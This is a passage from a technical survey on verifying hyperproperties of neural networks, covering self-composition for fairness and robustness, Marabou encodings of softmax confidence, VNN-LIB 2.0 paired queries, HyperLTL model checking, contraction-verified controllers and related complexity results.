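The first, net_In, generates the inputs to compare. It takes a point w from a box W, meaning that each coordinate of w lies in a fixed interval, and produces the inputs x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾ for v copies of the network. Every combination of inputs that satisfies the premise must come from some w, and no other combination may. The second network, net_Sat, takes these inputs and the resulting outputs, and returns a number that is at least 0 exactly when the conclusion holds. The composed network is

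net′(w) = net_Sat(x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾, f(x⁽¹⁾), …, f(x⁽ᵛ⁾)), where (x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᵛ⁾) = net_In(w).

Boetius and Leue prove that f satisfies the hyperproperty if and only if net′ is non-negative everywhere on W. The proof follows directly from the definitions. The hard part is building the auxiliary networks, whose weights are set by hand rather than trained so that they represent the premise and conclusion exactly.

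The basic parts come from ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b, min(a, b) = −max(−a, −b), |a| = max(a, −a).

For example, max(3, 5) = ReLU(−2) + 5 = 5. To express a logical formula, one turns each comparison "p ≥ q" into the number p − q, replaces "and" with min, and replaces "or" with max. With two classes and scores y₁ and y₂, two runs agree on the class when

max(min(y₁ − y₂, y′₁ − y′₂), min(y₂ − y₁, y′₂ − y′₁)) ≥ 0.

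The first min is non-negative if both runs favour class 1, and the second if both favour class 2. Boetius and Leue point out that an exact tie in one run counts as agreement with either class.

For exact fairness, the generator takes one person and outputs a version for each value of the protected attribute, using only linear operations. In the lending model, W is the interval from 0 to 1, net_In turns x into the pair (x, 0) and (x, 1), and net_Sat returns 0.5 minus the absolute difference between the two scores.

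For global robustness, the generator takes an input x and a shift τ whose coordinates lie between −δ and δ. It clips x + τ to the allowed domain using min and max, then outputs x and the clipped input. With δ = 0.01, for example, an income of 0.995 and a shift of 0.01 give 1.005, which the generator clips to 1. Clipping cannot move the second input further from the first, so every generated pair is within δ. Every allowed pair also comes from some shift. The scoring network then returns ε minus the largest change in any score.

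For a Lipschitz condition with constant K, the scoring network also uses the inputs and returns K‖x − x′‖ − ‖y − y′‖. The generator passes both inputs through unchanged because the condition applies to every pair of inputs.

These parts add neurons. Clipping takes two ReLUs per input coordinate, so a 784-pixel image needs 1,568 ReLUs before the first layer of either copy. A verifier that accepts linear constraints between inputs doesn't need these parts, because the user can state directly that x and x′ differ by at most δ.

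Boetius and Leue showed that the translation is correct, but they ran no experiments, so their paper doesn't establish whether verifiers can handle the result. They proposed the translation as a baseline for judging specialised methods, though they didn't expect it to replace those methods. They also proposed using it to check properties for which no specialised tool exists.

### Encoding confidence in Marabou

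Athavale and colleagues tested self-composition on their confidence-based property, which requires the network to assign two inputs the same class if it is confident about at least one of them. They used Marabou, an open-source verifier that represents each neuron's input and output as separate variables and searches for values that satisfy a list of constraints. If no such values exist, the property holds. The second copy of the network gets its own variables.

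Marabou looks for a violating pair, so the constraints describe the negation of the property:

cond(x, x′) ∧ conf(f(x)) > κ ∧ class(f(x)) ≠ class(f(x′)).

Here cond selects which pairs to compare, and conf and κ are the confidence and its threshold, as before. Marabou can handle ReLU, maximum, absolute value and linear constraints, but it has no operation that returns the index of the largest score, and no "≠". Athavale and colleagues therefore go through the classes one at a time. For class i, they require output i to equal the maximum in the first copy and to differ from the maximum in the second. They split "differ" into "less than" and "greater than", although only "less than" is possible because no output exceeds the maximum.

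The confidence is harder to encode. A classifier turns its scores z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides e^{z_i} by the sum of all n exponentials. Dividing top and bottom by e^{z_i} gives

softmax(z)_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} e^{z_j − z_i}) = Sig(z_i − LSE_{j≠i}(z_j)),

where Sig(t) = 1/(1 + e^{−t}) is the sigmoid function and LSE, short for log-sum-exp, is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials. Let m be the largest of the other n − 1 scores. The sum is at least e^m and at most (n − 1)e^m, so its logarithm lies between m and m + log(n − 1). Since the sigmoid is increasing,

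Sig(z_i − m − log(n − 1)) ≤ softmax(z)_i ≤ Sig(z_i − m).

Athavale and colleagues print the lower bound with + log(n − 1), which is wrong for more than two classes. With three equal scores, each class has probability 1/3, but the printed bound is Sig(log 2) = 2/3. With a minus sign, the bound is exactly 1/3. The error formula in their appendix also follows from the minus sign, so the mistake does not affect it.

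Marabou requires piecewise-linear functions and the sigmoid is still curved, so Athavale and colleagues replace it with 35 line segments that stay within 0.005 of the true value. They select the right segment by combining minimums and maximums, because Marabou has no "if" operation.

The encoding can be simpler for a fixed threshold κ. Sig(t) exceeds κ exactly when t exceeds log(κ/(1 − κ)), so for any input with confidence above κ, the top score must exceed every other score by more than log(κ/(1 − κ)). This margin is about 1.1 for κ = 0.75 and 6.9 for κ = 0.999. The condition is linear and needs no segments, and with two classes it is exactly equivalent to confidence above κ.

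### Results on four datasets

Athavale and colleagues trained small fully connected ReLU networks, with up to 50 neurons, on four public datasets:

- German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, classed as good or bad risks.
- Adult uses census data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.
- COMPAS is named after a commercial tool that judges and parole officers use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.
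- Law School follows about 27,000 students and predicts whether they pass the bar exam.

The networks' accuracies were 71%, 77%, 74% and 94% respectively. Extra neurons or layers did not improve them.

For global robustness, they varied the permitted distance and the confidence threshold. On German Credit, the distance ranged from 0.001 to 1.0. Marabou found violating pairs at thresholds below 0.7 and proved robustness above 0.75, even for the larger distances. A binary search found the 0.75 threshold in 45 seconds. The other three networks were robust at every threshold above 0.5, and each proof took 50 seconds or less.

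These proofs may be weaker than they look. If the numerical inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a distance close to 1 makes almost any two people with the same categorical attributes neighbours. A proof then means that, within each combination of categories, the network either gives nearly everyone the same class or is hardly ever confident. The accuracies are consistent with this. Always predicting "good" would be right for 70% of German Credit applicants, against 71% for the network. In the Adult data, always predicting an income of no more than $50,000 would be right for about 76% of people, against 77% for the network. Athavale and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but treat the accuracy of confidence levels as a separate problem.

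The fairness results are more informative, because they include failures:

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Confidence threshold | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | Gender | 0.5 | proved | 10.2 s |
| German Credit | Age | 0.5 | proved | 11.5 s |
| COMPAS | Gender | 0.5 | violating pair | 7.4 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.5 | violating pair | 18.3 s |
| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.99 | violating pair | 25.8 s |
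| COMPAS | Ethnicity | 0.999 | proved | 171 min 15 s |

For COMPAS and ethnicity, finding a violation at a threshold of 0.99 took 26 seconds, while proving that there were none at 0.999 took nearly three hours, about 400 times as long. A proof has to rule out every case, whereas a search can stop at the first violating pair. Three hours for two copies of a network with at most 50 neurons is discouraging for anyone hoping to use the method on much larger models. But German Credit took about ten seconds, so size alone does not determine the time.

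The proof at 0.999 also has a problem with its approximation. Athavale and colleagues' soundness theorem allows for a confidence error of about 0.171 with three classes, as in COMPAS. Certifying fairness above a confidence of κ therefore requires running the solver at κ − 0.171, which is 0.828 for a κ of 0.999. That run would have failed, because the violating pair from the 0.99 query also violates the property at any lower threshold. If the solver ran at 0.999, as the results suggest, the theorem guarantees fairness only for confidences above 1.17, which are impossible.

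The proof may still be right. The theorem assumes that the solver uses the lower bound on confidence, but the implementation is described as subtracting the largest other score, with no mention of a logarithm, and that gives the upper bound. If the upper bound never exceeds 0.999 for any violating pair, neither does the true confidence, and no shift is necessary. The error from the line segments remains. It can reach 0.005, more than the distance from 0.999 to 1, so the proof depends on the segments being more accurate than that at confidences near 1.

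Athavale and colleagues also ran the original network on a violating pair that Marabou had reported, and found a true confidence of 0.969. They conclude that the network is fair above a confidence of 0.999 and unfair below 0.969, with the range in between undecided. Anyone can confirm the violation at 0.969 by running the network on both inputs.

### What the confidence error means for many classes

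The error of 0.171 is one value of a general formula. Write α = e^{m − z_i}, so that the upper bound on confidence is 1/(1 + α) and the lower bound is 1/(1 + (n − 1)α). Their difference is

(n − 2)α / ((1 + α)(1 + (n − 1)α)).

It is largest at α = 1/√(n − 1), where it equals

(n − 2) / (√(n − 1) + 1)².

(The full error adds twice the error of the line segments.) For two classes the formula gives 0, so the only error in the confidence comes from the segments. The formula gives 0.17 for three classes, 0.33 for five and 0.5 for ten. With ten classes and α = 1/3, the true confidence could be anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. As the number of classes grows, the error approaches 1.

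Standard image benchmarks such as MNIST have ten classes, which is too many for the soundness theorem. The theorem requires the approximated confidence to be above 0.5, so with an error of 0.5 the certified confidence would have to be above 1. Athavale and colleagues put the limit at two to five outputs and say they need a more accurate approximation of softmax.

This limit comes from allowing for the worst error at every confidence level, and has nothing to do with the two copies. The bounds are much closer together when confidence is high. Suppose one uses the simple condition on the lead of the top score instead. Every input with true confidence above κ satisfies it, so a proof is sound for any number of classes. The cost is that the solver may report pairs whose true confidence is below κ, though never below

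κ / (κ + (n − 1)(1 − κ)).

With κ = 0.99, this is 0.98 for three classes and 0.92 for ten, which is tolerable. For a thousand classes it is 0.09, so a reported pair could have almost no confidence. Running the network on the pair shows whether it is spurious, but if it is, we still don't know whether the property holds.

### Writing a paired query in 2025 and 2026

While VNN-LIB 1.0 was the standard format, users had to construct the product network themselves and save it as a single file. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes several workarounds of this kind in the competition's benchmarks. One aircraft-taxiing benchmark added a connection that copied the network's inputs to its output layer, because the format could not relate outputs to inputs. A power-grid benchmark moved part of its specification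 into the network because the format had no trigonometric functions.

The same competition included monotonicity for pairs of inputs. The NN4Sys benchmark contains networks that estimate how many records a database query will return or choose the bitrate for a video stream. Some of its specifications require the larger of two inputs to produce a larger output. Another benchmark, on the remaining life of aircraft components, checked monotonicity only around given data points, so it did not need two free inputs.

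*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes two drawbacks of merging the copies into one file. First, the verifier no longer checks the file that the user deploys, so an error in the merging can invalidate the proof. Second, the verifier cannot detect that the two halves are the same network. If both copies range over the same inputs, a bound on a neuron in one copy also holds for the matching neuron in the other, but the verifier will compute it twice.

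Matthew Daggitt announced version 2.0 of the format on the mailing list *vnn-list* in December 2025. It allows a query to declare several networks and to mark one as equal to another. The question about the lending model's largest score gap looks roughly like this, apart from a line that gives the version:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input A real [2])
  (declare-output B real [1]))
(declare-network f-copy
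  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input C real [2])
  (declare-output D real [1]))
(assert (and (>= A[0] 0.0) (<= A[0] 1.0)))
(assert (== A[0] C[0]))
(assert (== A[1] 0.0))
(assert (== C[1] 1.0))
(assert (or (> (- B[0] D[0]) 0.5)
            (> (- D[0] B[0]) 0.5)))
```

Position 0 of each input holds the income and position 1 holds s. The assertions describe a pair of inputs that violates the bound, with equal incomes, different values of s, and scores more than 0.5 apart. No such pair exists, so the verifier should report that the query is unsatisfiable, which proves the bound. The type "real" lets the verifier reason about exact real numbers, even though the deployed network rounds.

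The "equal-to" line requires both declarations to use the same model file; two files that compute the same function do not qualify. A related keyword, "isomorphic-to", covers networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining. Roy and colleagues expect this information to make verifiers drastically more efficient, because bounds for one copy can be reused for the other, but they report no measurements.

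A verifier can comply with version 2.0 without accepting such a query. The standard lets a tool declare that it supports only one network, so that developers can adopt the new format without first adding the harder features. Ladner and colleagues report that tools in the 2026 competition handled most of the benchmarks written in version 2.0 and fell back on version 1.0 when a benchmark used a construct they did not support. Ladner and colleagues plan to use only version 2.0 in the next competition.

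Merged files therefore remain useful for now. α,β-CROWN, which won in 2025 and 2026, accepts general computation graphs (networks whose parts can branch and rejoin), including product networks. Boetius and Leue singled it out for this reason in 2023. Agate, a 2026 entrant, automates part of their idea by combining a network and its specification into one model that encodes whether a counterexample exists. It is an early prototype and came last of the 13 tools.

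Users can also write the question in a higher-level language and have software translate it. Cordeiro and colleagues describe two systems that do this, CAISAR and Vehicle. CAISAR supports specifications with several networks and can pass them to many different verifiers. Vehicle lets users write "for all" directly but connects to fewer tools.

An earlier language, from Xie, Kersting and Neider's *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), addresses a different weakness of paired queries, which is that counterexamples to global properties often lie outside the data the network would receive in use. For example, a violating pair of loan applicants may be two 19-year-olds with 30 years of work experience. The language lets a query apply several networks to several inputs. Some of these networks can be specification networks, trained to recognise things that are hard to define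 in logic. One could train a specification network to recognise realistic applicants and require it to accept both members of a pair. Unlike Boetius and Leue's auxiliary networks, however, a trained network makes mistakes, and the proof does not cover any real applicant it rejects as unrealistic.

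## HyperLTL and systems that act over time

A run of a lending model that gives each applicant one answer consists of one input and one output. Many other learned systems act repeatedly. A neural controller reads a drone's sensors and sets its motors, which affects the next sensor readings. A recurrent network carries information from one input to the next. A reinforcement-learning policy, a rule learned by trial and error for choosing actions, picks an action after every observation. A run of such a system is a sequence of steps that may never end.

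A formula about two inputs can miss violations in these systems. Suppose a recurrent network sets a borrower's credit limit each month and reads the protected attribute only in the first month. Two borrowers with identical payments could get the same limits for five months and different ones in the sixth, because the network's memory still depends on the attribute. An auditor who compares only the first month's outputs would miss this difference.

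*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that verifying a neural network alone is already difficult, and that verifying it together with the physical system it controls is often harder.

### From LTL to HyperLTL

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, describes a single run. It starts from atomic propositions, which are facts that are true or false at each step, such as "the boiler is on". Its main operators are:

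- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ: ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The variant φ W ψ is also true if ψ never happens, as long as φ holds forever. The formula G(request → F answer) means that every request eventually gets an answer.

A system satisfies an LTL formula if each of its runs does, so LTL can only express trace properties. Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014), in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, extended it to HyperLTL, which has this grammar:

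ψ ::= ∀π. ψ | ∃π. ψ | φ

φ ::= a_π | ¬φ | φ ∨ φ | X φ | φ U φ

The first line puts quantifiers over runs at the front, and the second builds the rest of the formula. The only new element in the second line is the tag on each atomic proposition, where a_π means that a holds in the run π. To evaluate a formula, one assigns a run of the system to each variable and moves through all the runs in step. At step 5, a_π means that a holds at step 5 of π, and a_π′ means that it holds at step 5 of π′.

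HyperLTL needs the tags to compare runs. An older logic, CTL*, also has quantifiers over runs, but Clarkson and colleagues show that after a second quantifier, a formula can no longer refer to the first run, so no CTL* formula can compare the two.

### Noninterference, fairness and robustness at every step

Clarkson and colleagues write observational determinism, the two-run reading of noninterference, as

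∀π. ∀π′. (l_π = l_π′) → G(o_π = o_π′),

where l is the public input and o the public output. Read aloud: for any two runs, if the public inputs agree at the first step, then the public outputs agree at every step. (With several input and output bits, "=" abbreviates agreement on each of them.)

This version suits a program that receives all its input at the start. For a controller that receives new input at each step, the obvious change is to require agreement throughout:

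∀π. ∀π′. G(l_π = l_π′) → G(o_π = o_π′).

In a feedback loop, this formula can excuse the very leak it should catch. Suppose a delivery robot's secret cargo makes it turn left at step 3 instead of right. From step 4 on, its camera sees a different street, so the public inputs no longer agree throughout. The premise is false and the formula places no demand on the pair. The repair is to require the outputs to agree for as long as the inputs have:

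∀π. ∀π′. (o_π = o_π′) W (l_π ≠ l_π′).

The two robots' inputs first differ at step 4, but their outputs already differ at step 3, which violates this formula. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) gives a closely related formula for components whose output reacts to an input one step later.

Step-by-step fairness has the same form. If l is the borrower's monthly record without the protected attribute and o is the credit limit, the formula requires two borrowers to have equal limits for as long as their records are equal. The feedback problem arises here too, since a lower limit this month can change next month's record.

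For robustness, let y be a controller's sensor reading and u its action:

∀π. ∀π′. (|u_π − u_π′| ≤ δ) W (|y_π − y_π′| > ε).

In words, the actions of two runs stay within δ of each other for as long as their readings have stayed within ε of each other. HyperLTL itself has no numbers, only facts that are true or false in a single run. If the readings have finitely many bits, one can write out the comparison bit by bit, but real-valued readings require an extension of the logic.

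Some requirements need more than two runs even without "there exists". Clarkson and colleagues express a limit of n bits on what a deterministic program may reveal about a uniformly distributed secret by requiring that no 2ⁿ + 1 runs with the same public inputs all have different public outputs. Checking a one-bit limit means comparing three runs at a time.

A step-by-step comparison also treats two runs as different if one does the same as the other but a step later, even where the delay is harmless. Yet it can miss information leaked through timing. Clarkson and colleagues give the example of a program that counts a secret number down to zero and never touches its public variables. It satisfies observational determinism, but anyone who can time it learns the secret.

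### A heating controller with three states

A heating controller with three states shows how the formulas differ. In *idle*, nothing happens. In *detected*, a motion sensor has found someone at home, which is secret. In *firing*, the boiler is on, which the neighbours can see. The controller starts in *idle* and can either stay there or move to *detected*. It always goes from *detected* to *firing*, and from *firing* back to *idle*.

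The system has no public inputs, so observational determinism becomes ∀π. ∀π′. G(on_π ↔ on_π′). This formula fails because one run stays idle forever while another goes from idle to detected to firing, so at the third step the boiler is on in only one of them.

Now add a timer that sometimes starts the boiler when nobody is home, so that the controller can also go straight from *idle* to *firing*. Observational determinism still fails, but it is no longer a sensible test, because the timer alone makes the boiler unpredictable. A weaker requirement, noninference, asks whether everything the neighbours see could also have happened in an empty house:

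∀π. ∃π′. G(¬home_π′ ∧ (on_π ↔ on_π′)).

This holds because every *detected* in any run can be replaced by *idle*. The timer allows the boiler to start from *idle*, so the result is another run of the controller, and it looks the same from outside.

Generalised noninterference asks for more:

∀π. ∀π′. ∃π″. G((home_π ↔ home_π″) ∧ (on_π′ ↔ on_π″)).

The third run must combine the secret events of the first with the public events of the second. Let π be the run that goes idle, detected, firing and then stays idle, and let π′ stay idle forever. In the third run, the sensor would have to detect someone at the second step and the boiler would have to stay off at the third, which the controller does not allow. So the formula fails, as it should, because a neighbour who sees that the boiler is off knows that the sensor detected nobody one step earlier. Noninference does not rule out this leak because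 it only protects the fact that someone is home, not the fact that the house is empty.

Macedo and Pacheco (2025), in *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models*, work through a larger case, a conference-review system with up to three reviewers and three papers. One reviewer is the observer. Papers assigned to that reviewer are public and all others are secret, with reviews as inputs and the editor's decisions as outputs. Their tool gives different verdicts for three kinds of editor:

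| How the editor decides on a paper | Noninterference | Generalised noninterference |
|---|---|---|
| Takes its most favourable review | holds | holds |
| Picks any of its reviews | fails | holds |
| Picks any review of any paper | fails | fails |

The second editor breaks noninterference only because identical reviews can lead to different decisions. The third can accept a public paper because of a secret review. Replacing the secret reviews with ones that all recommend rejection may make that acceptance impossible, so the acceptance tells the observer something about the secret reviews.

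### Checking formulas that only say "for all"

A model checker decides whether a system with finitely many states satisfies a formula. If the formula's only quantifiers are "for all", the checker can use self-composition. An example is checking the first heating controller, without the timer, against the formula ∀π. ∀π′. G(on_π ↔ on_π′).

First, the checker runs two copies of the system side by side. Each state of the combined system is a pair of states, one from each copy, so there are nine pairs, and the starting state is (idle, idle).

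Second, it negates the part after the quantifiers, which gives F(on_π ↮ on_π′), "at some step the boilers differ". It turns this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the two runs step by step and accepts them if they violate the property. This automaton needs two states, "no difference yet" and "difference found", and accepts once it reaches the second.

Third, it searches the combined system for a path that the automaton accepts. It finds (idle, idle), (idle, detected), (idle, firing), whose two halves are a violating pair. If the search had run out of pairs to visit without finding such a path, the formula would hold.

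Formulas that require something to happen eventually need a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if the run visits an accepting state infinitely often. The checker looks for a reachable loop through an accepting state. Apart from the extra copies of the system, this is ordinary LTL model checking. Finkbeiner describes how the tool MCHyper does this for hardware. The tool builds one circuit from k copies of the design and a monitor that detects violations, then gives that circuit to a standard checker.

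### Why each alternation forces a complementation

Generalised noninterference needs something more, because its counterexample is a pair of runs with no suitable third run.

An automaton can handle "there exists" by reading π and π′, guessing π″ one step at a time, and accepting if some sequence of guesses works. This step, called projection, takes little computation because it only deletes π″ from what the automaton reads. But the checker has to find the pairs that the automaton rejects, so it needs the complement, an automaton that accepts exactly those pairs. Swapping accepting and rejecting states does not produce the complement, because if one guess succeeds and another fails on the same pair, both the original automaton and the swapped one accept it.

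The complement has to follow all guesses at once. For the controller with the timer and the two runs above, it keeps the set of states that π″ could be in:

- Step 1: {idle}.
- Step 2: {detected}, because π detects someone here and the boiler is off in π′.
- Step 3: the empty set. The only state after *detected* is *firing*, but the boiler is off in π′.

An empty set means that every guess has failed, so the pair is a counterexample. An automaton with n states has 2ⁿ sets of states to track, which is about a million for 20 states and too many to list for 1,000. Infinite runs need further bookkeeping when the formula contains "eventually".

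For longer formulas, Finkbeiner describes an algorithm that removes the quantifiers one at a time, starting with the innermost. It handles "there exists" by projection. It rewrites "for all π" as "there is no π such that not", which requires complementing the automaton before and after a projection. The complementations between two neighbouring "for all" quantifiers cancel, but a complementation remains wherever the formula switches between "for all" and "there exists", so each alternation can make the automaton exponentially larger.

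Clarkson and colleagues built a prototype model checker for HyperLTL formulas with at most one quantifier alternation. It checked noninference, observational determinism and generalised noninterference on systems of up to 10 states in about 10 seconds or less, but could not handle systems approaching 1,000 states.

Later tools try to avoid complementation. One approach treats the formula as a game in which one player builds the "for all" runs step by step and the other answers with the "there exists" run. For noninference in the heating controller, the second player can win by copying the first player's moves but staying in *idle* whenever the other run enters *detected*. A winning strategy for the second player proves the formula, but that player may lose even when the formula is true, because the right answer can depend on moves the first player has not made yet. Another approach examines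 runs only up to a fixed length and may not determine whether the formula holds.

### Known complexity results

Finkbeiner summarises how the memory needed for checking grows with the number of states. If all quantifiers are of the same kind, the memory is proportional to the logarithm of the number of states, because a checker only has to store each copy's current state and guess the next move. Finkbeiner credits this result to a 2015 paper with Rabe and Sánchez. With one alternation, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it can be solved with memory polynomial in the number of states and is at least as hard as any other problem that can be solved within this limit. With two alternations, the memory needed becomes exponential, and each further alternation adds another exponential.

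Checking a HyperLTL formula with d quantifier alternations can require memory that grows as a tower of d exponentials in the formula's length, according to *Asynchronous Extensions of HyperLTL* (2021).

The problem's complexity also depends on the shape of the system. If the system has no loops, the problem stays within PSPACE however often the quantifiers alternate, and if its runs form a tree, logarithmic memory is enough. This helps with systems that stop after a fixed number of steps. But a tree that branches in two at each step has more than a million leaves after 20 steps, so the total computation can be large even when each state takes little work. The logarithmic result has the same limitation, because 30 binary variables already give a billion states.

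Formulas with alternations may be easier to check in practice than these worst cases suggest. *AutoHyper* (2023) tested randomly generated formulas with one to four alternations and found that checking those with several was more feasible than the theory implies. But random formulas may be easier than the ones people care about. People may also seldom need several alternations, since Clarkson and colleagues knew of no security policy that needs more than one.

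A separate problem is to decide whether any system could satisfy a formula, which would help catch contradictory specifications. For formulas that use only "for all", this is no harder than for LTL. Finkbeiner reports that the problem is undecidable for formulas of the form "for all, there exists", so no program can answer the question for every such formula.

### What the logic adds for a neural network

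For a deterministic network that produces one output and stops, HyperLTL adds nothing to the two-input formulas. Athavale and colleagues observe that such a network's runs correspond to its inputs. If we record the input and output together as a single state that repeats forever, every step is the same, so X φ, F φ and G φ all mean φ, and φ U ψ means ψ. Removing these redundant temporal operators leaves a formula about inputs and outputs alone. The formula can still alternate between "for all" and "there exists", as the definition of a backdoor does.

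A system that runs for a fixed number of steps can still be treated as a single large network. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* describes unrolling the control loop, so that each step gets its own copy of the network and the output of one copy affects the input of the next. Comparing two runs of 20 steps takes 40 copies of the network and 40 copies of a physics model.

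The HyperLTL algorithms are the natural tool when the number of steps has no fixed limit, but they assume finitely many states. A controller that reads real-valued sensors has infinitely many. One would first have to group its states into finitely many regions, and coarser regions produce more false alarms. Methods that construct a controller from a formula have the same restriction. *Controller Synthesis for Hyperproperties* (Bonakdarpour and Finkbeiner, 2021) proves that this problem is decidable when the system under control has finitely many states.

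### Verified controllers whose runs converge

Evidence on learned controllers is thin. The strongest results concern a single property of pairs of runs, contraction, and their proofs do not use HyperLTL. A controlled system is contracting if the distance between any two runs shrinks at every step by at least a fixed factor:

d(f(x), f(y)) ≤ ρ · d(x, y) for all states x and y, with ρ < 1,

where f gives the next state under the controller. This is a condition on one step of two runs, but it settles what happens at all later times. After k steps the distance is at most ρᵏ times what it was at the start.

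For example, let x be a room's deviation from its target temperature, and let the next deviation be 0.9x − 0.4·ReLU(x). The second term is a one-neuron controller that cools the room when it is too warm. This function has slope 0.5 above the target and 0.9 below it, so each step multiplies the gap between two runs by at most 0.9. Two runs that start one degree apart differ by at most 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12 degrees after 20 steps.

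With several state variables, ordinary distance often grows for a while even though the runs eventually converge. One then needs a distance that suits the system. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Contraction Metrics with Formal Guarantees for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, train a neural network that gives a matrix M(x) for each state, and require

(f(x) − f(y))ᵀ M(f(x)) (f(x) − f(y)) ≤ ρ² (x − y)ᵀ M(x) (x − y)

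for all x and y in a region that differ by at most ε in each variable. This is self-composition applied to the closed loop, and the verifier α,β-CROWN can check it. Earlier criteria used the derivative of f, which a ReLU controller does not have everywhere.

Checking only close pairs is enough because a chain of close states can connect two distant ones, and if every link shrinks, the whole chain shrinks. The same chain argument makes naive global robustness useless. Li and colleagues also have to prove that no run leaves the region, since the condition must apply again at each step. They report the first verified neural contraction metric for a system with a neural controller. The system is a pendulum, which has just two state variables, its angle and its speed.

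For smooth systems, the derivative describes how two very close runs separate, so one can check contraction at single states. *Verifying Closed-Loop Contractivity of Learning-Based Controllers via Partitioning* (2025) divides the region into boxes and bounds the relevant matrix on each. Its example is again an inverted pendulum. The bounds become exact as the boxes shrink, but dividing each of ten variables into ten intervals would give ten billion boxes.

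Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, handle a system with ten variables without dividing the region. They train a controller for a quadrotor drone, its metric and the proof together in under 10 minutes, excluding compilation. One of the two ideas that make this possible is to rearrange the formula before bounding it. In their one-variable example, the proof requires that a value never be positive. The usual form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which does not prove this, while the rearranged form gives −5 to 0, which does. The two forms are equal, but the usual one repeats quantities more often, and the bounds are computed as if each occurrence could vary independently.

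The second idea is to use a known theorem to reduce the number of cases in the final check. Bounds on each of the 100 entries of a 10 × 10 matrix give 2¹⁰⁰ extreme cases, more than 10³⁰. The theorem cuts these to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics processor can check in parallel.

However, two runs provably converge only while both runs, and the shortest path between them under the metric, stay inside the verified region. Harapanahalli and colleagues do not require runs to stay there. If a gust of wind pushes the drone out of the region, the proof no longer applies.

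### HyperLTL as a training objective

*HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) uses HyperLTL to train policies rather than to verify them. In one task, a firefighter must put out all the fires on a grid and a medic must reach all the victims. They must stay within two cells of each other, and the medic may not enter a burning cell until the firefighter has put out the fire. The formula has the form "for every path of the firefighter, there exists a path of the medic such that ...".

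HypRL first replaces "there exists a path" with a function that computes the medic's path from the firefighter's, a standard step in logic called Skolemisation. This function can then be learned. Next, HypRL turns the formula into a numerical reward. "Distance below 3" becomes 3 minus the distance, "and" becomes a minimum, G becomes a minimum over time, and F becomes a maximum over time. If the agents' distances at three steps are 1, 2 and 2, then "always below 3" scores min(2, 1, 1) = 1. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm then maximises the expected reward.

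On a 3 × 3 grid, the average time to put out the fires fell from 33 steps with a hand-designed reward to 19 with HypRL, and the time to rescue the victims fell from 787 to 144. On a 5 × 5 grid, the hand-designed reward did not lead to a rescue within 10,000 steps, while HypRL took about 8,060. These are clear improvements, but the policies are still poor, since Hsu and colleagues say that four moves are enough to put out the fires on the small grid.

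A second experiment tests safety more directly. Two agents cross a map to their goals and must not collide. The comparison includes a shield, a separate component that blocks unsafe actions. The table shows averages after 1,000 training episodes:

| Map | Steps: baseline | Steps: shield | Steps: HypRL | Collisions: baseline | Collisions: shield | Collisions: HypRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 28.0 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
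| Pentagon | 36.5 | 75.2 | 11.9 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 12.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.3 | 33.5 | 23.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

HypRL's agents were faster on three of the four maps. But on two of them, they collided at least as often as the baseline, within the margin of error, even though the formula forbids collisions. A reward discourages violations but does not rule them out, and HypRL does not verify the policy afterwards.

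These tasks are also less informative about hyperproperties than their formulas suggest. Both agents act in the same world at the same time, so a single trace of the joint system shows whether they collided. For fixed policies, avoiding collisions is therefore a trace property of the joint system. In fairness and noninterference, however, the two runs are alternatives, so only one of them actually happens.

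## How much harder the problem becomes

For ReLU networks that produce one output and stop, the complexity class, which describes how worst-case difficulty grows with the size of the network, is the same for fairness, monotonicity and noninterference as for ordinary verification. But a product network has twice as many neurons as the original, which can square the number of cases a verifier may have to search. These properties also cover every allowed input instead of a small neighbourhood, so many more neurons can switch between active and inactive.

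### A violating pair as a short certificate

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, which is evidence that anyone can check quickly. "Short" and "quickly" mean that the certificate's length and the checking time grow at most polynomially with the size of the question. The question "Does this network have a violating pair?" is in NP. For the lending model, the certificate is the pair (0.6, 0) and (0.6, 1), and checking it takes two runs of the network.

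In co-NP, the "no" answers have certificates instead. Deciding whether a network is fair is in co-NP because a violating pair proves that it isn't. Nobody knows a comparably short certificate for every fair network, and most complexity theorists believe that none exists in general. This is consistent with Athavale and colleagues' results on COMPAS, where proving fairness took far longer than finding a violating pair.

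The certificate argument has a gap, because inputs are real numbers, whose digits may never end. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) found this gap in the original proof that ReLU verification is in NP. They closed it by using a different certificate, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once the list is fixed, the network is linear, and a linear program can determine in polynomial time whether any input with that pattern violates the property.

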